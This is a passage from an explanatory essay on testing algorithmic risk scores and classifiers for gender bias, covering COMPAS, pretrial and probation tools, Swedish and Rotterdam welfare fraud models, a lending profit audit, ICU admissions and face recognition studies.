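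Rarer outcomes make the problem worse. *Equal Confusion Fairness* finds that a separate COMPAS score for violent reoffending flagged 35% of the women and 55% of the men who reoffended violently. The published percentages imply that only about 75 women in the data reoffended violently, so the 20-point gap has a margin of error of about 11 points.

COMPAS doesn't always have equal error rates for women and men, as its violence score shows. The score missed a larger share of reoffenders among women than among men, and it wrongly flagged a smaller share of the women who did not reoffend. But only 16% of the flagged women reoffended violently, compared with 34% of the flagged men. A critic could use the error rates to argue that the score is too lenient on women, or the reoffending rates among those flagged to argue that it is too harsh on them.

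### Hamilton's case against COMPAS

Melissa Hamilton, a legal scholar at the University of Surrey, concluded in 2019 that COMPAS is sexist. She analysed 6,172 of the Broward defendants and found that it systematically puts women in risk groups that are too high. According to Research Outreach's *Justice served* (2019), a magazine feature that she approved, 25% of the women rated high risk for violence went on to reoffend violently, compared with 52% of the men. These rates are higher than those in *Equal Confusion Fairness*, presumably because that paper also counts medium scores as flags, but in both analyses the women's rate is about half the men's.

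Hamilton gives two explanations. The developers trained the algorithm mostly on men, and they left out factors that matter more for women, such as trauma, past sexual victimisation, unstable relationships and parental stress. Northpointe sold a version for women, but Broward County did not use it, even though a 2010 study had already shown that men there reoffended at far higher rates than women.

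Her first explanation fits the general reoffending score well, as it did the car loan models. The second fits the AUCs less well. If the questionnaire lacked important information about women, the score should be noticeably worse at distinguishing higher-risk women from lower-risk ones, but it is only slightly worse. Questions about trauma might still improve the score, but its overstatement of women's risk could be corrected without them.

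"Sexist" is a reasonable word for a score that overstates women's risk when a correction is available. The Research Outreach feature goes further and says that COMPAS leads to unfair sentencing of women. Hamilton's figures compare scores with later offences, so they can't show what judges did. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on such tools, concludes that the tools have had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions so far, partly because judges often override them.

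### The same error among federal offenders

The Post Conviction Risk Assessment (PCRA) has the same fault as COMPAS. US probation officers use it to decide how much supervision and support to give people who are on probation or have left prison. It does not take account of gender. In 2016 Jennifer Skeem, John Monahan and Christopher Lowenkamp tested its predictions for 14,310 offenders. They had expected to find little bias.

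A study of reoffending scores found that they overestimated women's risk. Among people with "moderate" scores, 37% of women reoffended, compared with 52% of men, according to Palo Alto University's *Gender Equality is an Inequality in Risk Assessment*, a summary with long extracts from the study. At the same score, men were 1.53 times as likely as women to be arrested for any crime and 2.27 times as likely to be arrested for a violent one. Women scored slightly lower on average because men had longer criminal records, but the difference was too small to reflect women's lower risk.

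Skeem and her colleagues had found no such bias between Black and white offenders, for whom a PCRA score meant roughly the same risk. They argue that lawmakers who treat race and gender alike by excluding both can punish women too harshly. They propose keeping the score but interpreting it separately for women and men, so that an officer would know that a woman with 11 points has a lower risk than a man with 11. Corbett-Davies and Goel note that Wisconsin uses gender-specific tools for the same reason, and the state's supreme court allowed the use of gender in a COMPAS score in the Loomis case.

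### The case for equal error rates

Some people would reject Hamilton's conclusion because they think fairness requires equal error rates. In their view, neither a woman nor a man who will not reoffend has done anything to deserve detention. COMPAS flagged 32% of the women and 32% of the men in Broward who did not reoffend, so by this standard it treats women and men alike.

Chouldechova's work shows that if being flagged adds a fixed penalty, then among people who don't reoffend, two groups' average extra penalties differ by that penalty multiplied by the gap in false positive rates. Suppose every flagged defendant in Broward spent 30 extra days in jail. Among defendants with no new charge, women would average 9.6 extra days and men 9.7, while Black defendants would average about 13 and white defendants about 7.

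In *Post Hoc Interventions and Machine Bias*, the philosopher Lippert-Rasmussen argues against the rival standard, calibration. He argues that people do not consider a lack of calibration unfair bias in ordinary decisions such as hiring, and that it is hard to see why algorithms should be different. Few people would call an employer's interviews unfair just because the women rated "good" turned out to be slightly better workers than the men rated "good".

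He may be right that a lack of calibration isn't always unfair. But when a judge uses a score to decide whether to jail someone, it is hard to see how the court could justify jailing a woman at a level of risk for which it would release a man. The judge can't directly ensure equal treatment for defendants who won't reoffend, because she doesn't know who they are. She knows only the score, and in Broward the same score meant a lower risk for a woman than for a man.

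False positive rates also depend on who else is in the data. Suppose police started arresting women for trivial offences, and 300 more women entered the Broward data, none of whom had a flag or a new charge. The women's false positive rate would fall from 32% to 24%, but the same 288 women would still be wrongly flagged. Precision for women would still be 51%.

The most serious problem is that the equal error rates in Broward depend on the overestimate. Women reoffend at a lower rate, so if the court corrected their scores and applied the same risk threshold to everyone, it would wrongly flag a smaller share of women than of men. To make the rates equal again, it would have to flag extra women whose corrected scores were below the threshold. Corbett-Davies and Goel make this objection to equal error rates in general. They argue that when groups differ in risk, accurate scores will usually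 produce different error rates, and that forcing the rates to match means misclassifying people.

Calibration also has a weakness, because a score can be calibrated while ignoring differences between people of the same sex. A score that gave every woman a 36% risk and every man 47% would be perfectly calibrated for both sexes, but it would treat a woman with no record like one with ten convictions. Corbett-Davies and Goel compare this to redlining, in which banks judged applicants by their neighbourhood and ignored the applicants' finances. Evaluators therefore need to check both calibration and how well the score ranks people within each group.

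### Matching the measure to the decision

The right error measure depends on what happens to people who are flagged and on what the person using the score knows at the time.

| Use of the score | What to compare for women and men | Why |
|---|---|---|
| A judge decides whether to detain one defendant | Calibration at each score | The judge has to know what the number means for this person |
| A rule penalises everyone above a threshold | False positive rate, along with calibration | It shows how often people who would not reoffend pay the penalty |
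| An agency offers help to everyone flagged | False negative rate | It shows who needed help and did not get it |
| An agency has only a few places to give out | Precision | It shows how many places go to people who would have reoffended |
| A court chooses between two scores | AUC for each sex | It shows which score ranks people better, whatever the threshold |

Chouldechova points out that a high score can benefit the person scored, as it may with the PCRA, which officers use to direct services. In that case, women whose risk is overestimated get more help than men with the same actual risk. This does less harm than an overestimate in a bail hearing, unless the help is mostly extra supervision.

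None of these measures can determine where to set the threshold, a choice that Dyevre and Shahvaroughi call normative. An investigator should pick the measure before calculating the results, because anyone who saw the Broward table first could have chosen a row to support either conclusion.

### What recent tests find

The Public Safety Assessment (PSA) is now the most widely used pretrial score in the US. Hundreds of localities in at least 26 states have adopted it. It uses age, current charges and criminal history to give each defendant two scores from 1 to 6, one for the risk of missing court and one for the risk of a new arrest. It also flags people with a higher risk of violence.

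Zottola, Desmarais and Chen (2025), in *Local Validation of the Public Safety Assessment in Pennington County, South Dakota*, studied 4,570 cases in which the court had released the defendant without bail. Police rearrested 37.7% of the men and 36.3% of the women. With rearrest rates this close, there is almost no conflict between giving men and women equal error rates and giving them equal precision. Zottola and colleagues found no significant gender bias in the new-arrest score.

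Zottola and colleagues tested the PSA for bias by checking whether the risk of arrest rises more steeply with the score for one sex than for the other. That test alone would have missed the problem with the PCRA, where the two slopes were similar but women's risk was lower than men's at each score. They also report the arrest rates at every PSA score. At scores of 2 to 5, women's rates were slightly higher than men's, so there is no sign that the PSA overstated women's risk in that range.

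Similar base rates allow all the rates to match, but they don't guarantee it. Suppose the county flagged everyone with a new-arrest score of 5 or 6. According to the published figures, precision would be about 50% for men and 48% for women, but the false positive rate would be 31% for men and 24% for women. The score would also miss 62% of rearrested women and 49% of rearrested men. A larger share of men than women had high scores, although police rearrested both at about the same rate.

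The score for missing court predicted much worse for women than for men. Among men, 72% of those with the lowest score attended all their hearings, compared with 58% of those with the highest. Among women, the figure was 60% for both the lowest and highest scores, so a judge could learn almost nothing from the score about whether a woman would come to court. Zottola and colleagues recommend that the county stop using it to set conditions of release. The score had also worked differently for women and men in tests in four other places, though not always in the same direction.

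Results vary by place. *Where's the Bias* (DeMichele, Baumgartner and colleagues, 2024) found no evidence of sex bias in the PSA in Kentucky, where women and men missed court equally often. *Scaling Pretrial Risk Assessment* (Severson, Ferguson and Goldberg, 2025) tested the PSA on 10,872 felony cases in New Mexico. The score for missing court, which had failed for women in Pennington County, had an AUC of 0.73 for women and 0.70 for men. The score for new crimes had an AUC of 0.66 for women and 0.67 for men. The violence flag was poor for both sexes, with an AUC of 0.56 for women and 0.59 for men.

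Severson and colleagues suggest that the violence flag may be calibrated slightly differently for women and men. An AUC can't show this difference, just as it couldn't for COMPAS. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that very few studies of risk tools publish calibration figures, so a court can have a validated score without knowing whether a 5 means the same likelihood of reoffending for a woman as for a man.

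## Finding outcomes the system did not record: welfare checks and loans

ProPublica could look up new charges for defendants with low COMPAS scores as easily as for those with high ones. Often researchers can't look up everyone's outcome, because the decision determines whose outcomes are recorded. A welfare agency learns that a claim was wrong only if someone checks it, and a lender learns whether an applicant would repay only if it makes the loan. Researchers call this the *selective labels* problem.

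Suppose 1,000 women and 1,000 men claim a benefit, and 200 of each make a mistake on the form. Caseworkers are more suspicious of women, so they check 400 women and 200 men, picked at random within each sex. They find 80 mistakes by women and 40 by men. If the agency treats everyone it didn't check as correct, women seem to make twice as many mistakes as men. A model trained on those records will direct even more checks at women.

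Leaving out the unchecked people solves the problem in this example, since a fifth of both the checked women and the checked men had made a mistake. It doesn't work if the agency picks women and men in different ways. For example, the agency might check women after tip-offs, half of which are right, and check men by going through whole neighbourhoods, where one in five has made a mistake. Among the checked cases, women would then look two and a half times as risky as men, although the true rates are still equal.

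### A random sample of Swedish parents

The most direct way to find unrecorded outcomes is to check some people at random. Sweden's Social Insurance Agency did this with a benefit for parents who take time off work to care for a sick child. The agency also used a machine learning model to score the parents and pick some for investigation.

Lighthouse Reports' *How we investigated Sweden's Suspicion Machine* describes what the investigative newsroom and the newspaper Svenska Dagbladet found in the agency's data from 2017. That year 977,730 people applied for the benefit. The data cover 6,129 who were investigated, 5,082 chosen by the model and 1,047 chosen at random, and show whether each investigation found a mistake.

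In the random sample, women made no more mistakes than men. Yet the model flagged women more than 1.5 times as often as men, and among people who had made no mistake, it flagged women more than 1.7 times as often. Its precision was 1.08 times as high for men, so a flagged man was only slightly more likely than a flagged woman to have made a mistake.

An invented example with almost the same ratios shows how these figures fit together:

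| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Made a mistake | 30,000 | 30,000 |
| Flagged | 620 | 400 |
| Flagged, with a mistake | 310 | 216 |
| Flagged, without a mistake | 310 | 184 |
| Precision | 50% | 54% |
| False positive rate | 0.44% | 0.26% |

The agency could calculate its model's precision from the flagged cases alone. To calculate the false positive rate, it also needed to know how many women and men had made no mistake, and it had investigated almost none of those people. It could estimate these numbers from the random sample. An agency without such a sample would see only the precision figures, 50% and 54%, and might reasonably conclude that its model treated women and men much alike.

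Both false positive rates are tiny because the model flagged so few people, about one applicant in 190 in the real data. A woman who had filled in her form correctly was therefore very unlikely to be investigated because of the model, though considerably more likely than a man who had done the same.

#### How much 1,047 cases can show

The random sample had 460 men (43.94%) and 587 women. Arnek and Lovén (2018), in *Felaktiga utbetalningar av tillfällig föräldrapenning*, the agency's own report on the benefit, found errors in just over 30% of randomly checked cases. At that rate, the difference between women and men has a margin of error of nearly 6 percentage points. Even if the true rates were, for example, 33% for women and 27% for men, women would be only 1.2 times as likely to have made a mistake. Chance in the sample is therefore a poor explanation for why the model picked women 1.5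 times as often as men.

A better defence of the model is that it looks for the riskiest applicants, and women and men can be equally risky on average without being equally common among the riskiest. Perhaps women varied more than men, with more who were very careful and more who were very careless, in which case an accurate model would flag more women. The random sample can't rule this out, because it would have included only about five of the people the model flagged. The precision figures give this defence little support, since flagged women were slightly less likely than flagged men to have made a mistake, but they don't refute it. The agency could settle the question by comparing the mistake rates of women and men with the same score. It has not released the scores.

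A larger random sample would have helped. According to Arnek and Lovén, when the government in 2012 stopped requiring parents to send in a certificate of the child's absence, there was talk of randomly checking about 5% of applications, or nearly 200,000 a year. The agency never checked close to that many. A 5% sample would have included about 250 of the people the model flagged in 2017.

Choosing cases at random also doesn't ensure that their outcomes are recorded accurately. The caseworkers in these checks contacted employers and nurseries but did not establish whether a parent had meant to cheat, and Arnek and Lovén expected that the caseworkers had missed some errors. The agency nevertheless estimated fraud from a random sample, counting any application with at least two wrongly paid days as fraudulent. By that rule, nearly a quarter of the applications with mistakes were fraudulent.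 Lighthouse Reports calculated that a four-day rule would have reduced the share to just over 6%. The finding that women made no more mistakes than men therefore doesn't establish who cheated.

#### How the agency's own test let the model pass

The data came from a Swedish government inspectorate, the ISF, which had already concluded in 2018 that the model did not treat applicants equally. The ISF had compared each group's share of the mistakes in the random sample with its share of the mistakes the model found. The agency replied that it was unclear whether this was an accepted way to test for equal treatment, and designed its own procedure.

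That procedure begins by comparing a group's share of the random sample with its share of the people the model picked. The model fails this step if a group's share has doubled or halved, or has changed by more than 30 percentage points. Women made up 56% of the random sample and, judging by the selection rates, about 66% of the people the model picked, a rise well within the limits. The model would have failed only when women reached about 78% of the people it picked, because men's share would then have halved from 44% to 22%.

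Only a group that fails the first step goes on to the second, which compares its share of the people flagged with its share of those flagged correctly. The group fails if the two shares differ by more than 10 points. Lighthouse Reports ran the 2017 data through both steps, and women passed both. They were about 66% of the people flagged and, by the published ratios, about 64% of those flagged correctly. They would have failed the second step only if men's precision had been more than roughly one and a half times theirs.

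The more basic fault is that neither step uses the mistakes found in the random sample. The first counts who is in the sample but ignores what the caseworkers found, and the second doesn't use the sample at all. Those findings, which the agency already had, were the only evidence that could show whether women were being investigated out of proportion to their mistakes.

#### The agency's reply and the end of the model

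The agency did not dispute the analysis. It argued that being wrongly picked is no disadvantage, because a human investigator always makes the final decision. It also said, correctly, that its models were more accurate than random selection. Arnek and Lovén found clearly more errors in the cases the model picked.

The second point doesn't help the women who had done nothing wrong. The first is hard to accept because investigations delay payments. Lighthouse Reports (2024) found these delays and reported that some parents were left without money for essentials. Even when the decision is correct, the money can come too late for that month's rent. When asked why it had an equal treatment procedure if an investigation was no disadvantage, the agency said it had considered one "appropriate".

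The investigation appeared in November 2024. The following June, Sweden's data protection authority (IMY) opened an inquiry, partly in response to the Lighthouse article, according to its letter to the agency, *Tillsyn enligt dataskyddsförordningen*. In September 2025 the agency answered that it had stopped using the model a little over a month earlier. IMY closed the case in November because the processing it had meant to examine had stopped (*Beslut efter tillsyn enligt dataskyddsförordningen*, 2025), so no authority ruled on whether the model had discriminated against women.

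The agency gave a different reason for stopping. In Computer Weekly's *Swedish welfare authority suspends ‘discriminatory’ AI model*, it said it wanted to assess whether the model complied with the European Union's new AI law. It had no plans to bring the model back, because it now received data on absences from employers. This may be the best outcome for honest parents of either sex, because an employer's attendance records are direct evidence of whether a parent stayed at home, and the agency has less need to guess from personal characteristics.

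The published ratios describe the model as it was in 2017, and it may have changed before the agency withdrew it. The agency also refused to disclose the model's inputs, so nobody outside the agency knows whether the model used sex itself or selected women through a related input such as part-time work.

### Rotterdam, where the reporters had the model but not the outcomes

From 2017 to 2021, Rotterdam used a model to rank its roughly 30,000 welfare recipients by their risk of breaking the rules, and investigated about the top thousand each year. Lighthouse Reports (2023) obtained the model and could run it.

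Sex was one of the model's 315 inputs, along with age, languages spoken and caseworkers' comments on people's appearance. To isolate the effect of sex, the reporters ran a swap test on thousands of people at once, using two copies of the training data, one in which everyone was a man and one in which everyone was a woman. The model put 1.25 times as many people above the high-risk threshold when everyone was a woman as when everyone was a man. Changing a person from man to woman raised their score by an average of almost 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1. The gap between the real women and men was only half that, because the women's other characteristics partly offset the increase.

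The reporters therefore knew exactly how the model used a person's sex, which nobody outside the Swedish agency knows about its model, but they could not tell whether the penalty was a mistake. If women in Rotterdam broke the rules more often than otherwise similar men, raising their scores would have made the scores more accurate. Someone could still object to the penalty, as people object to insurers who price by sex, but that objection doesn't depend on how often women broke the rules.

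Rotterdam had the means to find out because it had investigated some recipients at random, and it found violations in about 21% of those cases. But Lighthouse Reports did not receive the results of individual investigations and could not tell which people in the data the city had chosen at random.

The training data gives some reason to distrust what the model learned. About half of the people in it had broken a rule, more than twice the rate in the random sample. The rate was higher because the data mixed random checks with anonymous tips and with "theme" investigations of particular groups, such as all the young men on welfare in one neighbourhood. As in the invented example, a difference in how the city picked women and men could have led to a difference in their scores. Youth raised scores more than any other characteristic, yet the data included only 52 people under 27, where a representative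 set of the same size would have had about 880.

The city said it had suspended the model after its own tests found bias it could not remove. In the city's own evaluation, the model was only 50% better at finding violations than random selection.

### A profit test for loans

A lender could use the Swedish remedy by making some loans at random, including to people it would normally refuse. Few lenders will, since many of those borrowers would default. But lenders have detailed records of the loans they made, and a difference in profit between groups can show that they charged one group too much.

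The sex-blind lender from the beginning predicted a 14% default rate for everyone, when the true rates were 10% for women and 15% for men. Suppose it makes one-year loans, loses the whole amount when a borrower defaults, and wants to earn 5% overall. It has to charge everyone about 22% interest. Because 90% of the women and 85% of the men repay, it earns 9.9% on loans to women and 3.8% on loans to men. The lender earns more from women because it overestimated their risk. With correct predictions, it would have charged women less and men more, and earned 5% from each.

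Coots, Bartlett and colleagues (2025), in *Algorithmic Bias in Lending*, applied this test to 79,251 three-year personal loans that an American online lending platform made in 2019. Software made every approval and pricing decision. The platform could not legally record borrowers' sex, so the audit used estimates based on first names.

The measure of profit is the *internal rate of return*, the yearly interest rate at which the repayments are worth exactly what the lender paid out. It depends on when the money came back as well as how much. Coots and colleagues added up the monthly payments for each sex and found that loans to women returned 9.1% a year and loans to men 8.3%. Women therefore seem to have paid too much for their risk compared with men. The economist Gary Becker proposed comparing lenders' returns across groups as a way to detect discrimination by banks.

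#### Why default rates are not enough

Comparing how often women and men default would be simpler, but a lower default rate among women doesn't prove that the lender was stricter with them, for the same reason that unequal precision did not prove that a court was unfair. A lender that applies the same limit to everyone will see more defaults among men if more of the men it accepts are close to that limit.

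Equal default rates can also hide a stricter rule for one group. Suppose a lender knows every applicant's risk of default exactly, and accepts men with a risk of up to 10% but women only up to 6%. Among 100 accepted men, 80 have a risk of 2% and 20 have a risk of 10%. Among 100 accepted women, 60 have a risk of 2% and 40 have a risk of 6%. Both groups have a default rate of 3.6%, yet the lender rejects women with a risk of 8% and accepts men with a risk of 10%.

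Economists call this problem *inframarginality*. Only the borrowers at the margin, whom the lender only just accepted, reveal its standard. A default rate also includes everyone inside the margin, most of whom would have got a loan under either rule.

Measuring profit largely avoids this difficulty when the lender sets a separate interest rate for each borrower. Riskier borrowers pay higher rates, so safe and risky loans should earn about the same, and a group's average profit should not depend on its mix of safe and risky people.

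#### Other explanations for the gap

That argument assumes that the lender wants the same return from every borrower, but this platform aimed for higher returns on riskier loans to compensate for the risk, according to a curve it gave Coots and colleagues. If women had been the riskier borrowers, the platform might have earned more from them on purpose.

They were not. The platform set higher target returns for men on average, and it lost a larger share of the money it lent to men. Its aversion to risk should have made loans to men slightly *more* profitable. The gap of 0.8 points therefore probably understates how far the prices favoured men.

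Men might also have been better at shopping around. If men turned down expensive offers and women accepted them, the loans men took would be less profitable than those women took, even if the platform's offers were fair. To test this, Coots and colleagues used a second dataset of 125,345 applications from 2021 to 2023, which included the offers people received. They fitted a formula that predicted a loan's return from its size, its interest rate and the borrower's risk. They then applied it to every approved applicant as if each had accepted the first offer. Loans to men still had lower predicted returns than loans to women.

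This answer is less certain than the one about risk, because the formula is based on people who took their loans and the test applies it to people who didn't, who may have differed in ways the data don't capture. According to the audit, some of these estimates are extrapolations.

A lender might also charge women more because it thinks they will pay more, whatever their risk. A profit test can't distinguish this from an honest overestimate of that risk. Coots and colleagues don't consider this a weakness. On their reading of US law, a test for discrimination should catch such pricing, because courts have not accepted "market forces" as an excuse for these differences in lending.

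#### Rebuilding the lender's model

The obvious way to find out where the gap came from would have been to compare the platform's predictions with whether borrowers defaulted, but the platform withheld its risk scores. It did share all the information it had used to calculate them, so Coots and colleagues trained their own model on the same inputs, without sex or race. They divided the loans into five parts and predicted the defaults in each part with a model trained on the other four, so that no loan was used to predict its own outcome.

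The rebuilt model was well calibrated for men but slightly overestimated women's risk. A second version, which was given estimates of each borrower's sex and race, was calibrated for both. Its AUC was 0.667, compared with 0.665 for the version without them. In the European car loans, adding sex had also changed the predictions for women but hardly changed overall performance.

The rebuilt model may still differ from the real one, so a further check uses the interest rates instead. The platform charged higher rates when its score was higher, so a woman and a man with the same rate must have had roughly the same score. At any given rate, women defaulted less often than men. This tests the calibration of a score the researchers never saw, and a regulator could run the same test on any lender whose interest rates and defaults it can see.

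Coots and colleagues estimate that the version with sex and race would have raised the share of women approved by 1.5 percentage points and lowered the share of men approved by 0.5 points. On average, men's interest rates would have risen by 0.3 points and women's would have barely changed, perhaps because some of the newly approved women would have been riskier than those already borrowing. US lending law forbids using either characteristic, so these estimates only illustrate how much the error mattered.

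#### What the audit could not see

The test covers only people who got a loan. A lender could refuse every second woman for no reason and charge the rest fair prices, and its profits from women and men would still match. Coots and colleagues say that they tested prices, not approvals. The platform did not record whether the people it turned away would have repaid, and the only ways to find out are to lend to some of them or to get records of how they repaid other lenders.

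Estimating sex from first names will put some loans in the wrong group, which usually makes the two groups look more alike. The true gap in returns may therefore be somewhat larger than 0.8 points.

The audit also covers only one platform. Its finding about women matches the car loan results and CGAP's reports from developing markets, so it is unlikely to be a fluke, but the gap could be much larger or smaller elsewhere.

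### Why the Apple Card complaints could not settle the matter

In November 2019 a technology entrepreneur complained on Twitter that his limit on Apple's new credit card was 20 times his wife's, although they filed joint tax returns. A co-founder of Apple replied that something similar had happened to him and his wife. Within days Goldman Sachs, which issued the card, raised both women's limits to match their husbands'.

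A credit limit is the bank's decision, so it can't show whether the decision was right. Checking that requires knowing whether the woman repays, and the tweets didn't include that information. They were also a selective sample, because couples in which the wife got the higher limit had no reason to join in.

The New York State Department of Financial Services analysed the applications of nearly 400,000 New Yorkers for its *Report on Apple Card Investigation* (2021). It found no unlawful discrimination, and women and men with equivalent credit characteristics had similar results. Many of the couples who complained had assumed that sharing their finances entitled them to the same terms, but their credit records differed. For example, only one partner might be named on the mortgage, or one might hold several cards and the other only one.

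This was a good answer to the charge that the bank had judged women by a different standard, but it doesn't answer the question in the lending audit. Coots and colleagues point out that if a model doesn't use sex, an investigator who compares women and men who are alike in everything it does use will find no difference. This follows from how the model works, and it would be equally true if the model overestimated every woman's risk.

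Some people, for instance, have a short credit record because they have never managed a large debt. A wife may have one because the mortgage is in her husband's name, although she has paid half of it for years. If the second reason is more common among women, a bank that treats all short records alike will overestimate women's risk, even though it gives equal terms to everyone with the same record.

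To check for this, the New York State Department of Financial Services would have had to compare how women and men with the same limit and interest rate later repaid. Its report gives no such figures. The applications it studied came from the card's first few months, when there was little repayment to examine, though more than a year had passed by the time the report was published. The department cautioned that its findings did not prove that women have equal access to credit, and that credit scores can perpetuate past discrimination even when lenders obey the law.

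### Estimating the missing outcomes: admission to intensive care

When nobody can collect the missing outcomes, researchers can try to estimate them with a statistical model of the decision itself. Sadhuka, Lin and colleagues (2025) did this in *A Bayesian Model for Multi-stage Censoring*, using about 425,000 visits to a Boston hospital's emergency department. Doctors made these decisions, not an algorithm, but the difficulty is the same. The data record whether a patient died in hospital, so they contain no outcome for anyone who was sent home.

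The admission figures are suggestive but hard to interpret:

| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Admitted to the hospital | 46% | 52% |
| Admitted to intensive care | 5.7% | 8.0% |
| Died, of those in intensive care | 13.1% | 12.4% |

Fewer women may have gone to intensive care because fewer were dangerously ill. The slightly higher death rate among those who did go may be another case of inframarginality, since it is an average over everyone admitted. But together, the two facts are what one would expect if doctors waited until women were sicker before admitting them, because fewer women would then be admitted and those who were would be in a worse state.

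Sadhuka and colleagues turned this reasoning into a model with three parts. The first is each patient's risk of dying, which depends on what staff recorded on arrival, such as heart rate, oxygen level and main complaint. The second is a random element added to that risk, because the doctor also notices things that nobody writes down, such as slurred speech. The third is a pair of thresholds with which the doctor compares the result. Patients below the lower threshold go home, those between the two go to an ordinary ward, and those above the higher one go to intensive care. The researchers fitted the model to women and men separately to find the values that best reproduced both who was admitted and who died.

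The estimated threshold for intensive care was a 5.1% risk of death for women and 4.5% for men. On this estimate, a man with a 4.8% risk would go to intensive care and a woman with the same risk would not. The 95% interval for the difference is 0.2 to 0.8 percentage points, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance in the sample. The estimated thresholds for hospital admission were 0.43% for women and 0.32% for men.

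Researchers originally developed this method to study police searches, where officers find out what a driver is carrying only if they search the car. It estimates the margin directly, which a plain comparison of death rates doesn't do, but the answer depends on assumptions about people whose outcomes nobody saw. In simulations, the model predicted the missing outcomes better than simpler methods, with an AUC of 0.79 against 0.74 for the next best. But the simulated patients were generated by the same rules that the model assumes. If real doctors don't decide by comparing a risk with a fixed threshold, the simulations can't show how far off the estimates are.

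Sadhuka and colleagues call the gap small and say they can't explain it with their model. Women may have arrived more often when intensive care was nearly full, or had other illnesses missing from the data. Treatment also complicates the result, as it did with VioGén. The deaths in the data happened after patients had received care, so if intensive care saved more men than women with the same initial risk, that could appear in the model as a difference in thresholds.

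Some of this uncertainty is avoidable. For example, a hospital would have to estimate much less if it used a register of deaths to find out which of the patients it sent home died in the following month.

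## Checking systems that measure: faces, voices and pictures of occupations

Someone testing a speech recogniser can play the recording and write down what the speaker said, whereas a hospital has to wait to learn whether a patient it sent home survived. The tester also chooses whom to record, so no earlier decision has hidden anyone's outcome. The tester can still choose the wrong people or count the errors badly. When a program guesses a person's gender from a photograph, the photograph may not contain the right answer.

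### Guessing gender from a face

*Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) tested programs that label a photographed face "female" or "male". Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ sold these programs to software developers. None of the three reported accuracy on the standard tests, which would have revealed little about darker-skinned women anyway. These women made up only 4.4% of the people in one set of photographs that the US government had released, so a program could have mislabelled all of them and still been right more than 95% of the time.

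Buolamwini and Gebru therefore built their own test from the official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. They chose these countries because their parliaments had many women and because skin colour differs greatly between the African and Nordic ones. A dermatologist rated each person's skin on a six-point scale, which the researchers divided into a lighter and a darker half. They ran the three programs in April and May 2017, with these results:

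| Share given the wrong label | Microsoft | Face++ | IBM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 6.3% | 10.0% | 12.1% |
| Women | 10.7% | 21.3% | 20.3% |
| Men | 2.6% | 0.7% | 5.6% |
| Darker-skinned women | 20.8% | 34.5% | 34.7% |
| Darker-skinned men | 6.0% | 0.7% | 12.0% |
| Lighter-skinned women | 1.7% | 6.0% | 7.1% |
| Lighter-skinned men | 0.0% | 0.8% | 0.3% |

Darker-skinned women were 21% of the people in the test but accounted for between 61% and 72% of the mistakes. Comparing all women with all men would have shown a gap in every program, but not that the mistakes were concentrated among darker-skinned women. Microsoft's program made fewer mistakes about lighter-skinned women than about darker-skinned men.

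The choice of error measure matters here too. Microsoft's program was right 96.5% of the time when it answered "female" and 91.7% of the time when it answered "male". (The paper lists these figures as true positive rates, but they are precision.) A developer who looked only at precision would have thought the program more reliable for women, but "female" answers were right more often because most of the program's mistakes were calling women men.

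Poor photographs might have explained some of the results, since the African portraits were generally of lower quality than the European ones. The South African portraits were an exception, and they showed both darker and lighter faces. Among these, Microsoft's program mislabelled 23.8% of the darker-skinned women and nobody else. The comparison with darker-skinned men is convincing because each group had well over a hundred people. The comparison with lighter-skinned women is weaker because there were only about 27 of them, so the program could have made no mistakes by luck even if its true error rate for them was 10%.

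#### What the companies changed

Buolamwini and Gebru's paper reached the three companies in December 2017, two months before the public learned which companies it covered. All three released new versions, IBM within about two months and the others within about six. In a repeat of the test on the same portraits in August 2018, the gap between the best and worst of the four groups had shrunk from 20.8 percentage points to 1.5 for Microsoft, from 33.7 to 3.6 for Face++, and from 34.4 to 16.7 for IBM.

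The repeat also covered Amazon and Kairos, which the original study had not named. Their programs mislabelled 31.4% and 22.5% of the darker-skinned women, and none of the lighter-skinned men. Public criticism seems to explain why the three named companies did better, but nobody had tested Amazon and Kairos in 2017, so they may have been improving too. The three named companies could also have collected the portraits from the parliaments' websites and tuned their programs to them, in which case the new versions would do less well on other faces.

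On a copy of the test, IBM reported an error rate of 3.5% for darker-skinned women, compared with 17.0% in the independent repeat. IBM counted only the answers in which its program was at least 99% confident. This leaves out many of the hardest faces, and in 2017 the program had been least confident about darker-skinned women. The 3.5% figure is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how many people were left out.

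These figures are out of date, because IBM left the face recognition market in 2020 and Microsoft has since withdrawn the gender label from its face service. Microsoft gave existing customers until 30 June 2023 to stop using the label.

### Matching a face to an identity

The programs tested in *Gender Shades* classified faces by gender and did not identify people, although the New York Times reported the 2018 results under the headline "Facial Recognition Is Accurate, if You're a White Guy". Mistaking a woman for a man is a different error from mistaking her for a wanted shoplifter, and the error rate for the first task does not measure how often the second error happens. Patrick Grother, who works on the industry-wide tests of face recognition at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), said that any discussion of demographic differences is incomplete unless it distinguishes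 between the tasks (NIST, 2019).

To match faces, a program compares two photographs and gives them a similarity score. If the score is above a threshold, the program treats the photographs as showing the same person. It can make a *false match*, treating two people as the same person, or a *false non-match*, failing to connect two photographs of the same person. If the program is used to unlock a phone, a false match lets a stranger in and a false non-match keeps the owner out.

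NIST's *FRTE Demographics* explains how the institute compares false match rates for women and men. The institute compares good-quality portraits of two different people of the same sex, age group and region of birth. It sets each program's threshold so that about 3 in 100,000 comparisons overall produce a false match. It then averages the rates for each sex over 25 combinations of age and region, and divides the women's average by the men's. The average is a geometric mean (the 25th root of the product of the 25 rates), which keeps one very high rate from dominating the result.

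In 2019 NIST found more false matches among women than among men. The difference was consistent across programs and sets of photographs but smaller than the differences by race, according to the text of the findings on Explore AI Ethics (2019). In a June presentation, *Face Recognition*, Grother (2026) reports that false match rates still depend on demographic group for most programs submitted since 2019.

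One of his examples is a March 2023 program from Innovatrics. Its false match rate was about 1 in 72 for Nigerian women over 65 and 1 in 16,000 for Polish men aged 20 to 35. The first rate is more than 200 times the second, but the two groups differ in age and country as well as sex. In the same chart, the rate for Nigerian men over 65 was about 1 in 590, so within that age group and country the women's rate was eight times the men's. Among people aged 20 to 35, women's rates were roughly two to four times men's in each of the six countries shown.

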